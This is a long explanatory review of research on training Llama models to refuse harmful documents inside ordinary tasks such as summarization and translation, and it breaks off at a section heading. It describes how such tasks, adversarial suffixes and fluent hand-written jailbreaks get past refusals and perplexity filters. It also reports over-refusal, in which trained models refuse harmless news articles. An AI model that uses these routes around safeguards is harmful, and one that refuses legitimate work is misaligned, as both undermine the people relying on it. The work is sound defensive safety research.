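# Cross-Task Defense: training language models to refuse harmful documents in ordinary text tasks

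## The weakness: models that refuse harmful questions but summarize harmful documents

Large language models learn from very large amounts of text to continue or answer whatever a user types. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, and most research on this training has dealt with short questions. *Cross-Task Defense* (Fu, Xiao et al., 2024) studies a different case, in which a user gives the model a long document that teaches something harmful and asks for an ordinary text task, such as a summary or a translation. Yu Fu and six co-authors from the University of California, Riverside, Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles presented the paper in June 2024 at TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language processing in Mexico City. They trained two small models from Meta's Llama family, each with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to refuse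 such tasks on harmful documents while still doing them on harmless text.

One document in the test set is a guide to breaking into a secured site, covering the preparation, the break-in and the aftermath. The prompt ends with a request for a three-sentence summary. Before the extra training, Llama 2 summarized the guide stage by stage. Afterwards, it replied that it could not summarize the article because giving instructions for illegal acts is unethical, warned of criminal charges, and offered advice on protecting one's own property. The reply slightly misses the point, since the user already had the instructions and wanted them shorter, but the training was meant to produce this behavior.

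The break-in guide is a harmful document (the paper calls it a "malicious document"), meaning a text supplied by the user whose content a safety-trained model would refuse to write. "Summarize this" is a benign task, an instruction that is harmless in itself. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between task-level refusal, where the model refuses because of what the user wants done, and content-level refusal, where it refuses because of the material. It found that models as recent as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro still often process such material, and that translation is now among the tasks where safeguards are weakest.

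### How models learn to refuse

A language model trained only on raw text just continues the text it is given. Instruction tuning, which is further training on pairs of instructions and desired answers, turns it into an assistant that does what a user asks. Safety training then teaches it when not to comply, usually by giving a refusal, a reply that declines the request, often with a reason. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to produce what it would normally refuse.

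*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta did this for its chat models. Meta started with publicly available instruction-tuning data, then collected 27,540 higher-quality examples from annotators. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two candidate answers and picked the better one. Meta trained a separate program, the reward model, to predict their choices and score any answer, then trained the chat model further to produce answers with high scores. Helpfulness and safety can conflict (detailed instructions for making a bomb might count as helpful), so Meta trained one reward model for each.

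A chat model's refusals therefore depend a good deal on which prompts the safety annotators wrote. If nearly all of those prompts are questions from people who openly want something dangerous, the model gets little training on polite requests to summarize a dangerous text.

### Why filters for unnatural text miss harmful documents

A harmful question states its harmful request openly, usually in a single sentence. Attackers can get around a model's refusal by adding an adversarial suffix, a string of odd characters and word fragments found by a computer search. Andy Zou and colleagues published the best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, in 2023.

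Such suffixes look like nonsense, which gives defenders something to detect. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, measured how badly a prompt surprises GPT-2, an older and openly available language model. Perplexity is the standard measure:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right]$$

Here *x* is a text of *t* tokens (words or pieces of words), and each *p* is the probability GPT-2 gave a token after reading the ones before it. If GPT-2 gave every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Ordinary English prose has low perplexity. Nearly 90% of the machine-made attacks that Alon and Kamfonas generated scored above 1,000. Some harmless prompts also scored very high, including computer code, mathematics and very short phrases, so they trained a classifier on both perplexity and prompt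 length. On test data, it caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks.

The same classifier missed all 23 hand-written jailbreaks in the test data because they read like normal text. A break-in guide would also read like normal text to this kind of filter, which measures fluency, not meaning, since the guide has no suffix and its sentences are grammatical. Fu and colleagues write in the 2024 paper that perplexity classifiers do not readily detect long harmful documents. Neither they nor Alon and Kamfonas tested this, but the result on hand-written jailbreaks makes it very likely.

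### The 2023 study: refusal rates by task

The group had found the weakness half a year earlier. *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks* (Fu, Li and colleagues, December 2023, later published at the ACL 2024 conference) tested whether a model's willingness to process a harmful document depends on the task the user requests. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the use of computers to work with human language.) The tests used Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, so the figures come from an earlier generation of systems.

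They first wanted harmful documents that a safety-trained model had refused to write. They used adversarial suffixes to make Llama 2 and Vicuna answer 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test collection. This produced 8,386 texts. After they removed texts in other languages and texts that were mostly repetition, 6,985 documents remained, with an average length of 1,520 tokens. The documents do not contain the suffixes.

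Because the nearly 7,000 documents came from about 500 requests, many were near-duplicates. To keep a few popular subjects from dominating the results, the researchers grouped the documents by similarity into 1,000 clusters and took one from each to form a subset called Diverse-Topic. Two more subsets hold the 1,000 documents that an automatic toxicity scorer rated most harmful and the 1,000 it rated least harmful. A further set, Beaver, comes from BeaverTails, a public collection of model answers that people had labeled as safe or unsafe.

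They then put each document into eight settings. Seven paired it with a task instruction from FLAN, a collection of prompt templates for standard language tasks, and the eighth gave the model the document alone.

Their measure was the task process rate, the share of documents on which the model carries out the task instead of refusing:

$$\text{task process rate}=100\times\frac{\text{outputs without a refusal phrase}}{\text{all documents tested}}$$

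The processing rate should be low for harmful documents and high for harmless ones. A program computes it with a quick but crude check, searching each output for a fixed list of stock refusal phrases. An output that contains any of them counts as a refusal, and every other output counts as processed, whatever its quality.

The smaller Llama 2 model gave these rates on Diverse-Topic, with nothing in the prompt except the task and the document:

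| Setting | What the prompt asks for | Task process rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | A brief summary | 31.6 |
| Case conversion | Capital letters restored to a lower-case text | 24.3 |
| Sentiment analysis | A judgment of the text's sentiment | 19.2 |
| No instruction | Nothing; the document stands alone | 17.2 |
| Topic classification | A label such as business or sport | 17.0 |
| Next sentence prediction | The sentence that comes next | 11.3 |
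| Question answering | An answer to a question about the text | 10.2 |
| Translation | A Chinese version of the English text | 10.1 |

(The first version of the paper prints these figures under the name Beaver in one table. Its other tables, and the revised version of June 2024, show that they belong to Diverse-Topic.)

The model refused most of the time in every setting, but how often it failed to refuse varied between tasks by far more than chance would explain. With 1,000 documents, random variation accounts for about three percentage points either way, and the failure rate for summarization was more than twenty points above that for translation. The pattern was similar when Fu and colleagues averaged over five differently worded prompts per task, so it doesn't depend on one choice of words. Compared with giving the model the document and no instruction, asking for a summary nearly doubled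 the failure rate and asking for a translation cut it by about two fifths, although neither request changes what the document teaches.

Models were less likely to process more toxic documents. The summarization rate was 17.4% on the most toxic documents and 39.0% on the least toxic, and the translation rates were 2.3% and 19.0%. The larger model was no safer than the smaller one. The reported percentage changes imply that its rates on Diverse-Topic were about 44% for summarization and 13% for translation, both higher than the smaller model's.

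Of the tasks whose outputs pass on the most harmful content, the model strictly refused only translation. The researchers had expected it to refuse most firmly on all such tasks, and scored the outputs with an automatic harmfulness classifier to check. Summaries, translations and case conversions scored highest because they keep much of the original, while sentiment labels scored low. The model refused summarization and case conversion less than any other task, although their outputs were about as harmful as translations.

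The evidence beyond Llama 2 is thinner. Three other open models, Vicuna, ChatGLM2 and Falcon, processed nearly every harmful document on every task, and "Cross-Task Defense" excluded them on the grounds that they had no relevant safety training. The paper also tested Google's Gemini Pro on 100 documents. When all the documents went through one long conversation, Gemini summarized 28 and translated 4, which looks like the Llama 2 pattern. With a fresh conversation for each document, it summarized 42 and translated 39. The paper treats both results as confirming a gap between tasks, but the second difference, three documents in a hundred, is too small to confirm one. The fresh conversations do show that Gemini also processed many harmful documents.

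The study also found that once a model has complied on a weakly protected task, it can become less likely to refuse on other tasks, so even better-protected tasks may be at risk.

### Why summarization is weakly protected

Fu and colleagues speculate that the differences come from uneven training. Instruction-tuning collections contain many standard language tasks, such as summarization and translation, so a model gets a lot of practice doing them whenever someone asks. Safety training concentrates on questions without an accompanying document. On this account, the model learns to be careful mainly with questions, so it still helps when a familiar task contains a harmful document.

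Meta's own figures fit part of this account. In the human preference data that *Llama 2* lists for reward modeling, prompts average 15.7 tokens in Anthropic's harmlessness set and 31.4 in Meta's own set, which pools safety and helpfulness. OpenAI's summarization data, one of the public sources Meta used for helpfulness, averages 336 tokens per prompt. A harmful document of 1,520 tokens is nearly a hundred times as long as the average prompt in the Anthropic set. But *Llama 2* also reports that Meta set aside millions of instruction examples from outside sources in favor of fewer, better ones, so it is hard to know how much practice the finished chat models had in summarizing.

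Cross-Task Defense tested whether models let more harmful text through when it is long, as they should if safety training covers mainly short texts. The test used three sets of 1,000 answers labeled harmful in BeaverTails: the longest, the shortest and a random selection. The longest texts had the highest process rate on every task except case conversion and next sentence prediction. Cross-Task Defense suggests that these two tasks seldom appear in instruction tuning, so the model has no strong tendency to perform them on long texts.

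This is suggestive but falls well short of proof. Long harmful answers may differ from short ones in subject or severity as well as length, and nobody in the study trained a model on longer safety examples to see whether the difference went away. The table of rates also counts against the account. Translation was the best-protected task, even though Cross-Task Defense describes it as a staple of instruction tuning, and case conversion was the second least protected, even though it is supposed to be rare there. Uneven training may well explain why documents in general get past the model more easily than questions do, but it does not explain the order of the tasks well.

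Developers can attempt a repair without the full explanation, however. If safety training lacked examples of harmful documents inside benign tasks, they can write such examples, attach refusals and train on them. Fu and colleagues try this in their 2024 paper to learn whether it closes the gap, which task is most important to train on for refusals to carry over to the others, and how much ordinary usefulness the model loses.

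## Building the refusal examples and training the model

Fu and colleagues (2024) adapted a training method that Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had used for short requests. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* mixed up to 2,000 refusals of dangerous requests into 20,000 ordinary instructions, and a few hundred refusals were enough to make small open models much safer. *Cross-Task Defense* keeps the mixture of refusals and ordinary instructions, but each of its refusal examples combines a task instruction, a harmful document and a refusal as the target answer.

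Refusals of short requests would probably not have been enough. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models to refuse questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others to refuse instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The models trained on questions followed harmful instructions more often, although the subjects were the same. In *Multitask Mayhem*, Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) later trained GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B with 200 of Bianchi's examples. Before this training, none of the models answered a harmful writing request, but GPT-4o-mini answered 91.8% of the harmful translation prompts. Adding Bianchi's refusals typically did not reduce how often the models answered harmful translation and classification prompts. A new set of refusals covering all four tested tasks did.

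### Collecting the harmful documents

The training set contains 2,000 harmful documents with an average length of 703 tokens. Some come from the 2023 dataset, which contains answers that attacked models wrote to harmful requests. The rest are BeaverTails texts that people labeled harmful. Both origins give some reason to think a model should refuse the text.

The BeaverTails labels are imperfect for this purpose. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) asked annotators to judge each question and answer together. A reply such as "yes, that would work" can be harmful after one question and innocent after another, so an answer labeled harmful may be harmless as a standalone document. In the smaller release of about 30,000 pairs, only one person judged each pair. In the larger release, where pairs had 3.34 judgments on average, annotators agreed on whether a pair was safe 81.68% of the time.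 Any harmless text paired with a refusal trains the model to refuse harmless text. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which also builds safety training data from BeaverTails, keeps only items with at least three judgments, all in agreement.

Fu and colleagues do not say how many documents came from each source. The answers in the smaller BeaverTails release average 61 words and cannot exceed 512 tokens, so if the team used that release, many of the 2,000 documents must be longer texts from the 2023 dataset.

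### Writing the refusals

The researchers generated the refusals with Llama 2 7B. They gave it a system prompt, a standing instruction placed ahead of the user's message, because this made it refuse more reliably. They sampled its replies at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 1, the model draws tokens according to its own probabilities, and lower values favor the likelier tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to about 88% and 12%, so the replies still vary, but less than they would at 1.

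The researchers wanted a wide range of refusals, each suited to its document, so they rejected a single template ("I'm sorry, I can't help with that"), though it would have been simpler. There is a good case for this, because a model can learn to produce one fixed sentence without using anything in the document, but it has to draw on the text to predict a refusal that mentions trespassing. The model also picks up the style of the refusals it is trained on. Bianchi and colleagues found that MPT-7b-chat, whose training data contained many evasive replies, often answered harmful requests by claiming not to understand them. *Think Before Refusal (2025)* goes further and adds reasons to the refusals in its training set, which is meant to reduce wrongful refusals.

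A program then kept the replies that matched a list of stock refusal phrases, the same kind of check as in the 2023 study. This check could accept a reply that opens with an apology and then summarizes the document anyway. It could also reject a refusal in unusual words, reducing the variety the researchers wanted. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains (2026)* avoids phrase matching when it measures refusals, because matching undercounts them by an amount that depends on the model's style. Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write their safe replies and reviewed them by hand.

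The filter may also have left mostly clear cases in the training set. If Llama 2 never refused a document, even with the system prompt, there was no refusal to pair with it, and such documents may be the ones whose harm is hardest to spot.

### Wording the tasks

Each document needs an instruction. Fu and colleagues used five tasks from the 2023 study: summarization, translation, sentiment analysis, case conversion and next sentence prediction. They took the wording of the instructions from FLAN, using different wordings for training and testing, and varied the instruction's position relative to the document. Without these changes, a model could do well in the tests just by recognizing a sentence from its training.

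### Three training objectives

The simplest objective uses refusals only:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\theta}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i^-\mid a,x_i^-)$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *N* for the number of refusal examples and *a* for the task instruction. The *i*-th harmful document is *x*ᵢ⁻ and its refusal is *y*ᵢ⁻. The term *p* is the model's probability of producing the whole refusal, given the instruction and the document.

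The logarithm of a probability is at most zero, so training has to increase this sum. The paper calls the sum a loss, but training normally decreases a loss. The usual loss is the same expression with a minus sign in front, as in *Discern Truth from Falsehood (2026)*. With the minus sign, a 50-token refusal has a loss of 5.3 if the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, and 0.5 if each probability rises to 0.99.

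On its own, this objective would teach a model to refuse everything. Every target is a refusal, and nothing in the sum gets worse when the model also refuses a recipe or a news report. The easiest way to improve the score is to make refusals likelier after any input. The second objective therefore adds harmless examples with normal answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\theta}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p(y_i^+\mid x^+)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i^-\mid a,x_i^-)$$

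*M* is the number of harmless examples, *x*⁺ is a harmless input and *y*ᵢ⁺ is the helpful answer to it. A model that refuses everything now does badly on the first sum. This objective is for single-task training, where *a* is always the same task, such as summarization.

Mixed training spreads the refusals over *k* tasks with instructions *a*₁ to *a*ₖ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\theta}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log p(y_i^-\mid a_j,x_i^-)\right]+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p(y_i^+\mid a,x_i^+)$$

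*B* is the number of refusal examples per task. With five tasks and 500 refusals, *B* is 100. Keeping the total fixed makes the comparison with single-task training fair, since both use the same number of refusals. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that an equal division may not be best, because some tasks may need more examples than others. The formula also leaves open whether the tasks share documents. Taken literally, it pairs the same *B* documents with every task, which would give a mixed model only a fifth as many different documents as a single-task model.

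### How many refusals to add

For the harmless part, Fu and colleagues used 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions with machine-written answers. They added 10, 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 refusal examples and trained a separate model for each amount. These are small shares of the whole:

| Refusal examples | Share of all training items | Average number in a batch of 128 | Per task in mixed training |
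|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.06 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.6 | 20 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 3.1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 6.1 | 200 |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 11.6 | 400 |

A batch is the group of examples the model processes before each update to its parameters. With 500 refusals, the training set has 20,500 examples, and three passes through it take about 480 updates. Each batch therefore has about three examples that train the model to refuse and 125 that train it to help.

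Results from Bianchi and colleagues give reason to expect so few examples to work. They picked 2,000 questions at random from Anthropic's red-team data, a collection of attempts to make a model misbehave, and had GPT-3.5 turn them into instructions. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these, with safe replies, to 20,000 Alpaca examples and trained Falcon 7B and the 7B and 13B Llama 1 models on the mix. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce them substantially.

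Training on too many safety examples caused over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues tested the models on 50 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The 7-billion-parameter Llama trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them with exaggerated caution. The test was small, and the researchers chose the prompts to provoke this mistake, so the rate in everyday use would be much lower. Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the problem. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the model scored 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

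### Training with LoRA

Training two models on five tasks, with five amounts of training data for each, takes 50 single-task runs, and mixed training adds ten more. Adjusting all 7 billion parameters in every run would take a lot of compute, so Fu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

A language model stores most of its parameters in large matrices, or grids of numbers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave the original matrix *W*₀ as it is and train two thin matrices, here called *U* and *V*, whose product is added to it:

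$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,UV$$

If *W*₀ is a *d* × *d* matrix, then *U* is *d* × *r* and *V* is *r* × *d*, where *r* is the rank. The constant *α* scales the addition to *W*₀. One of *U* and *V* starts as all zeros, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins.

In the 7-billion-parameter Llama models, *d* is 4,096, so a full matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, *U* and *V* together hold 65,536. Fu and colleagues applied LoRA to the query and value matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. Queries help determine how much each earlier token matters to the current one, and values carry the information taken from those tokens. In total, training changes about 4.2 million numbers, or 0.06% of the model. Hu and colleagues found that such small additions matched or beat full training on a range of language tasks, but they did not test refusal of harmful documents.

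Fu and colleagues write that they followed Bianchi's LoRA setup. Both groups did use the query and value matrices of Llama, batches of 128 and a dropout of 0.05 (dropout randomly switches off part of the network during training to discourage memorizing). Other settings differ:

| Setting | Bianchi and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rank *r* | 4 | 8 |
| Constant *α* | 16 | 15 |
| Learning rate (size of each adjustment) | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
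| Passes through the data | 4 | 3 |
| Maximum length of an example, in tokens | 512 | 1,024 |

The best number of refusal examples can depend on such settings, so Bianchi's 500 to 1,000 is only a rough guide for the new data.

Long documents made the higher length limit necessary, but even 1,024 tokens are too few for the average document in the 2023 dataset. The researchers may have chosen shorter documents, which would fit the average of 703, but they do not explain what they did with examples over the limit. The refusal comes at the end of each example, so cutting off the end would remove it first, and the model would learn nothing from the example.

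### Refusing the format instead of the content

A more serious gap is that Fu and colleagues do not describe adding harmless documents with the same five tasks and normal answers. Every refusal example consists of a standard text task and a document, often a long one, while the harmless examples are general Alpaca instructions, most of them short. A model could therefore fit the training data almost perfectly by learning to refuse any text task on a long document, whatever the document contains.

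This is an inference from the published description of the data, and it may be wrong. Alpaca contains some requests to summarize or translate a short passage, which should discourage the shortcut. The refusals are also tailored to their documents, so a model still has to use the content to predict them well. The third formula shows an instruction *a* beside the harmless inputs, which could mean that these inputs shared the same tasks as the harmful documents, although the paper describes them only as Alpaca instructions.

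Work on short prompts makes the worry plausible. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their models became overcautious partly because the training data had too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, studied models that users train further for a specific task, and found that safety examples work better when they copy the format and style of the user's data. In their setting, the user's harmless examples also have that format, so the model cannot rely on format alone to decide when to refuse. Fu and colleagues matched the format only in their harmful examples.

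Later training methods supply the missing examples, which are harmless prompts that a model might wrongly refuse. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning (2026)* collects harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, samples four answers to each from the model and keeps one that is not a refusal as the target. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models (2026)* trains on harmful prompts and on harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and adds a loss term that pushes the model's internal representations of the two groups apart. For a model trained to refuse harmful documents, the equivalent would be to add news reports, recipes and repair manuals under the same five task instructions, each with a real summary or translation as the target.

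## Testing the trained model: what it blocks and what it wrongly refuses

Fu and colleagues tested the trained models on three sets of 100 documents each. The harmful set comes from Diverse-Topic, the varied subset of their 2023 dataset. One harmless set contains BeaverTails texts that people had labeled safe. Many of these texts answer provocative questions, so they are closer to harmful material than most writing. The other harmless set contains news articles from CNN/DailyMail, which was not used in the safety training. The tests use the same five tasks as the training.

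With 100 documents, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and a rate near 95% by about four, so small differences in the results could easily be due to chance.

The harmful test documents also come from a source that supplied part of the training data. The researchers do not say whether they kept the test documents out of the training set. Even if they did, the 2023 dataset contains many near-duplicates, so a test document may well have one in the training set. All of the harmful test documents, and none of the harmless ones, are answers that Llama 2 or Vicuna wrote under attack, so a model could score well by recognizing the style of those answers. Testing it on harmless step-by-step guides written by the same two models would have been a useful check.

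### Training and testing on the same task

In the first experiment, Fu and colleagues trained each model on refusal examples for one task, then tested it on harmful documents in the same task. They conclude that 500 examples work best of the five amounts they tried, since larger amounts added little or made the model refuse less. The models blocked only about 30% of harmful documents in case conversion, the hardest task to protect.

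In the paper's case conversion test, Llama 2 processed 99% of the documents after training with 10 refusal examples, 90% with 100, 75% with 500, 81% with 1,000 and 85% with 2,000. The caption for these figures describes the documents as benign, but the text discusses them as harmful. The text is almost certainly right, because processing 75% means blocking 25%, which is close to the 30% given in the text, and the text also reports that 2,000 examples did worse than 500 on this task.

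Fu and colleagues do not explain the odd result that training on four times as many refusals made a model refuse less often. Some of the difference may be luck, since they report no repeated runs and each figure probably describes a single trained model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained small models five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, one version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama fulfilled 73% of harmful requests and another 82%. That spread is nearly as wide as the gap between Llama 2's results at 500 and 2,000 examples.

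Fu and colleagues also chose 500 using the same 100 documents they used to report its success, which makes the choice look slightly better than it is. It was a reasonable setting for these models, but the experiment is too small to support a general rule.

### Do refusals carry over to other tasks?

Nobody can write refusal examples for every task a user might think of, so cross-task transfer matters more than success on the training task. Fu and colleagues took each single-task model and tested it on the four tasks it had not practiced refusing. The table gives the average share of harmful documents it still processed, so lower is better:

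| Model and number of refusal examples | Summarization | Sentiment analysis | Translation | Case conversion | Next sentence prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, 100 | 86.8 | 90.8 | 87.0 | 82.0 | 88.8 |
| Llama 1, 500 | 57.5 | 41.8 | 36.3 | 49.3 | 34.5 |
| Llama 1, 1,000 | 46.5 | 69.0 | 32.3 | 46.3 | 33.0 |
| Llama 1, 2,000 | 22.0 | 56.8 | 34.0 | 41.3 | 33.5 |
| Llama 2, 100 | 55.3 | 73.3 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 59.3 |
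| Llama 2, 500 | 38.0 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 59.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama 2, 1,000 | 47.0 | 66.8 | 51.0 | 67.0 | 55.5 |
| Llama 2, 2,000 | 46.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 | 65.3 | 59.0 |

(Each column heading is the task used in training.)

Refusals learned on one task transfer to others. After training on 10 refusal examples, both models still processed at least 93% of harmful documents, whatever the training task. After training on 500 summarization refusals, Llama 2 processed 38.0% of harmful documents on four tasks for which it had seen no refusals.

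Fu and colleagues conclude more strongly that both models do best when trained on summarization. They connect this with their 2023 finding that summarization was the least protected task, and suggest that developers repair the weakest task first. Summarization was the best training task for Llama 2 with 100 or more examples, but for Llama 1 only with 2,000. With 500 examples, the number the paper recommends, summarization was the worst of the five training tasks for Llama 1, and next sentence prediction was the best.

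The columns are also not strictly comparable, because each leaves out its own training task and so averages over a different set of four. For instance, the summarization column includes translation where the translation column includes summarization, and the other three tasks are the same. At 500 examples, Llama 2's averages in these two columns differ by 16.3 points. If the rates on the three shared tasks were equal, the rates on the remaining task in each column would have to differ by about 65 points, which is unlikely. At 1,000 examples the averages differ by only 4 points, which a 16-point difference on that task would explain. So summarization probably was the best choice for Llama 2 at 500 examples, but one model at one setting is weak evidence for the advice to start with the weakest task.

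The two models trained on 500 case conversion refusals refused harmful documents less often in case conversion than in the other four tasks, which they had not practiced. Llama 2 processed 75% of harmful documents in case conversion and 59.5% in the other tasks, while Llama 1 processed 74% and 49.3%. This suggests that a shortage of case conversion examples did not cause the low refusal rate on that task. One possible explanation is that case conversion is nearly pure copying, so a model can do it word by word with little use of the meaning, but nobody has tested this.

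### Mixed training and its cost

Mixed training helped with case conversion, even though Llama 2 saw only 100 refusals for that task instead of 500. The rate at which it processed harmful documents fell from 75% to 30%. Training on a variety of tasks evidently helped more than adding examples of the one task. Fu and colleagues also report improvements on nearly all the other tasks.

Refusing more harmful documents is only useful if the model keeps working on harmless ones. These are the process rates at 500 refusal examples, in percent:

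| Model and training | Harmful documents, case conversion | Harmless BeaverTails texts, summary | News articles, summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, single-task | 74 | 92 | 82 |
| Llama 1, mixed | 20 | 83 | 29 |
| Llama 2, single-task | 75 | 93 | 97 |
| Llama 2, mixed | 30 | 87 | 96 |

Mixed training made Llama 2 block 45 more harmful case conversions out of a hundred, far more than chance would produce. The model also wrongly refused six more harmless BeaverTails summaries and one more news summary. Sampling error could explain both increases, although a real increase of a few percentage points is also possible.

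After mixed training, Llama 1 refused 71% of ordinary news articles, and 91% when the training included 1,000 or 2,000 refusals. Single-task training also made it refuse many ordinary articles when the number of refusals was large. The summarization model trained with 2,000 refusals had the best transfer score in the study, since it processed only 22.0% of harmful documents, but it had mostly learned to refuse and summarized only 28% of news articles.

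Llama 1 also refused news much more often than the BeaverTails texts, although the news was further from anything dangerous. This fits the suspected shortcut of refusing any text task on a long document, since news articles are usually much longer than BeaverTails answers. Length may not be the only reason, because news often covers crime and war, but the pattern is hard to explain if the refusals were based on harm. Llama 2 was trained on the same data and does not show this pattern.

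The paper's text and table give different rates of wrongful refusal for Llama 1. According to the text, with 500 examples the model rejected about 30% of harmless BeaverTails requests and 80% of news requests. The table's figures, for summarization alone, are 8% and 18%. The higher numbers may be averages over all five tasks, which the paper shows in a chart, but Fu and colleagues do not say so.

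The practical effect of these rates depends on how rare harmful documents are. Suppose a service receives 10,000 documents, of which 100 (1%) are harmful. The calculation has to combine two tasks, because the table gives refusal rates for harmful documents in case conversion and for harmless documents in summarization. Llama 2 with mixed training would block 70 of the harmful documents, compared with 25 under single-task training. If the other 9,900 documents were like the news articles, it would refuse 396 of them, 99 more than under single-task training. If they were like the BeaverTails texts, it would refuse 1,287, which is 594 more. In both cases, most of the refused documents would be harmless. For Llama 1, mixed training would block 54 more harmful documents but also refuse 5,247 more news articles.

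Fu and colleagues acknowledge that mixed training still lets many harmful documents through and that better defenses are needed. They describe Llama 1's over-refusal as overfitting, and mixed training made it worse in the figures above.

### What was Llama 2 like before the training?

After training on 10 refusal examples, Llama 2 processed between 93.0% and 97.3% of harmful documents on five tasks not covered in that training. In 2023, Fu and colleagues tested the original chat model on the same tasks, using the larger collection from which these documents come, and it processed between 10.1% and 31.6%. This comparison indicates that the model had lost most of its original refusals and that the 10 examples did not restore them.

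One explanation is that the 2024 experiments started from the base version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained only on raw text and had not trained to refuse requests. The other is that they started from the chat version, and training on the 20,000 harmless Alpaca examples weakened its tendency to refuse.

Fu and colleagues never state whether they trained the base or chat version of Llama 2, and the evidence is mixed. They use the name "LLaMA-2-7B" for the strongly safety-trained model that wrote the refusals, which must be the chat version. They also specify that they trained Llama 2 "without system prompt", which makes most sense for a chat model. But they adapted their method from Bianchi and colleagues, who started from a Llama 1 model with no safety training, and Llama 1 had no official chat version. One would also expect a process rate above 93% from a base model that had just learned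 to follow instructions.

It is well documented that training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on the Alpaca dataset for one pass, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, found a larger effect in a newer model, Gemma 3 1B. They trained it on 1,000 harmless English examples, after checking that none touched on safety, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 30.2% to 65.5%, averaged over three runs. With a gentler LoRA setting, the share still rose to 44.1%.

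The size of the training steps matters here. Hawkins and colleagues estimate an effective learning rate by multiplying the learning rate by *α*/*r*, the factor that scales LoRA's addition to the model. This gives 0.0004 for their stronger setting and about 0.00056 for Fu and colleagues, who also used 20 times as many harmless examples and made three passes over the data instead of one. Severe erosion of a chat model is therefore plausible.

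It is not certain, though, because the effect varies a lot between models. Under the same stronger setting, Llama 3.2 1B rose only from 34.5% to 38.4%, and Qwen3 0.6B fell from 83.2% to 69.8%, possibly because its general quality had declined. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that safety generally worsened in the first two passes through harmless data and then recovered. Their two 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they had started. Fraser and colleagues saw no such recovery in the open models they tested over five passes. The effect also depends on the task. In *Multitask-Bench*, training on code generation and translation weakened refusals most.

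If both models were base versions, the experiment shows that a few hundred refusals can teach a model a skill it never had, and that Llama 2 learned to tell harmful from harmless documents better than Llama 1 did. That difference would probably come from how Meta trained the two models on raw text.

If Llama 2 was the chat version, it had already been through Meta's safety and helpfulness training, and Llama 1 had not. Llama 2's better balance might then come from that earlier training, some of which may have survived training on the Alpaca examples, and the comparison would be weak evidence for the new method. The method would also look much less effective. The Llama 2 model that transferred best processed 38.0% of harmful documents on its four untrained tasks, while the unmodified chat model's 2023 rates on those tasks average 16.2%, so a developer who already had the chat model would have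 done better not to retrain it.

Work on another chat model shows how this can happen. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 500 of Bianchi's safety examples reversed about half of that increase, bringing the rate down to 19.7%. Adding 1,000 did no better, with a rate of 22.1%.

Testing Llama 2 before any new training, and again after training on Alpaca alone, would have settled most of this for that model. If erosion is the cause, there may be a way to reduce it. Fraser and colleagues had a small Llama model write its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and in Dolly, a similar collection, and then trained it on those answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than the versions trained on the original answers, which suggests that unfamiliar answers do more of the damage than training itself.

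### What counts as processing a document

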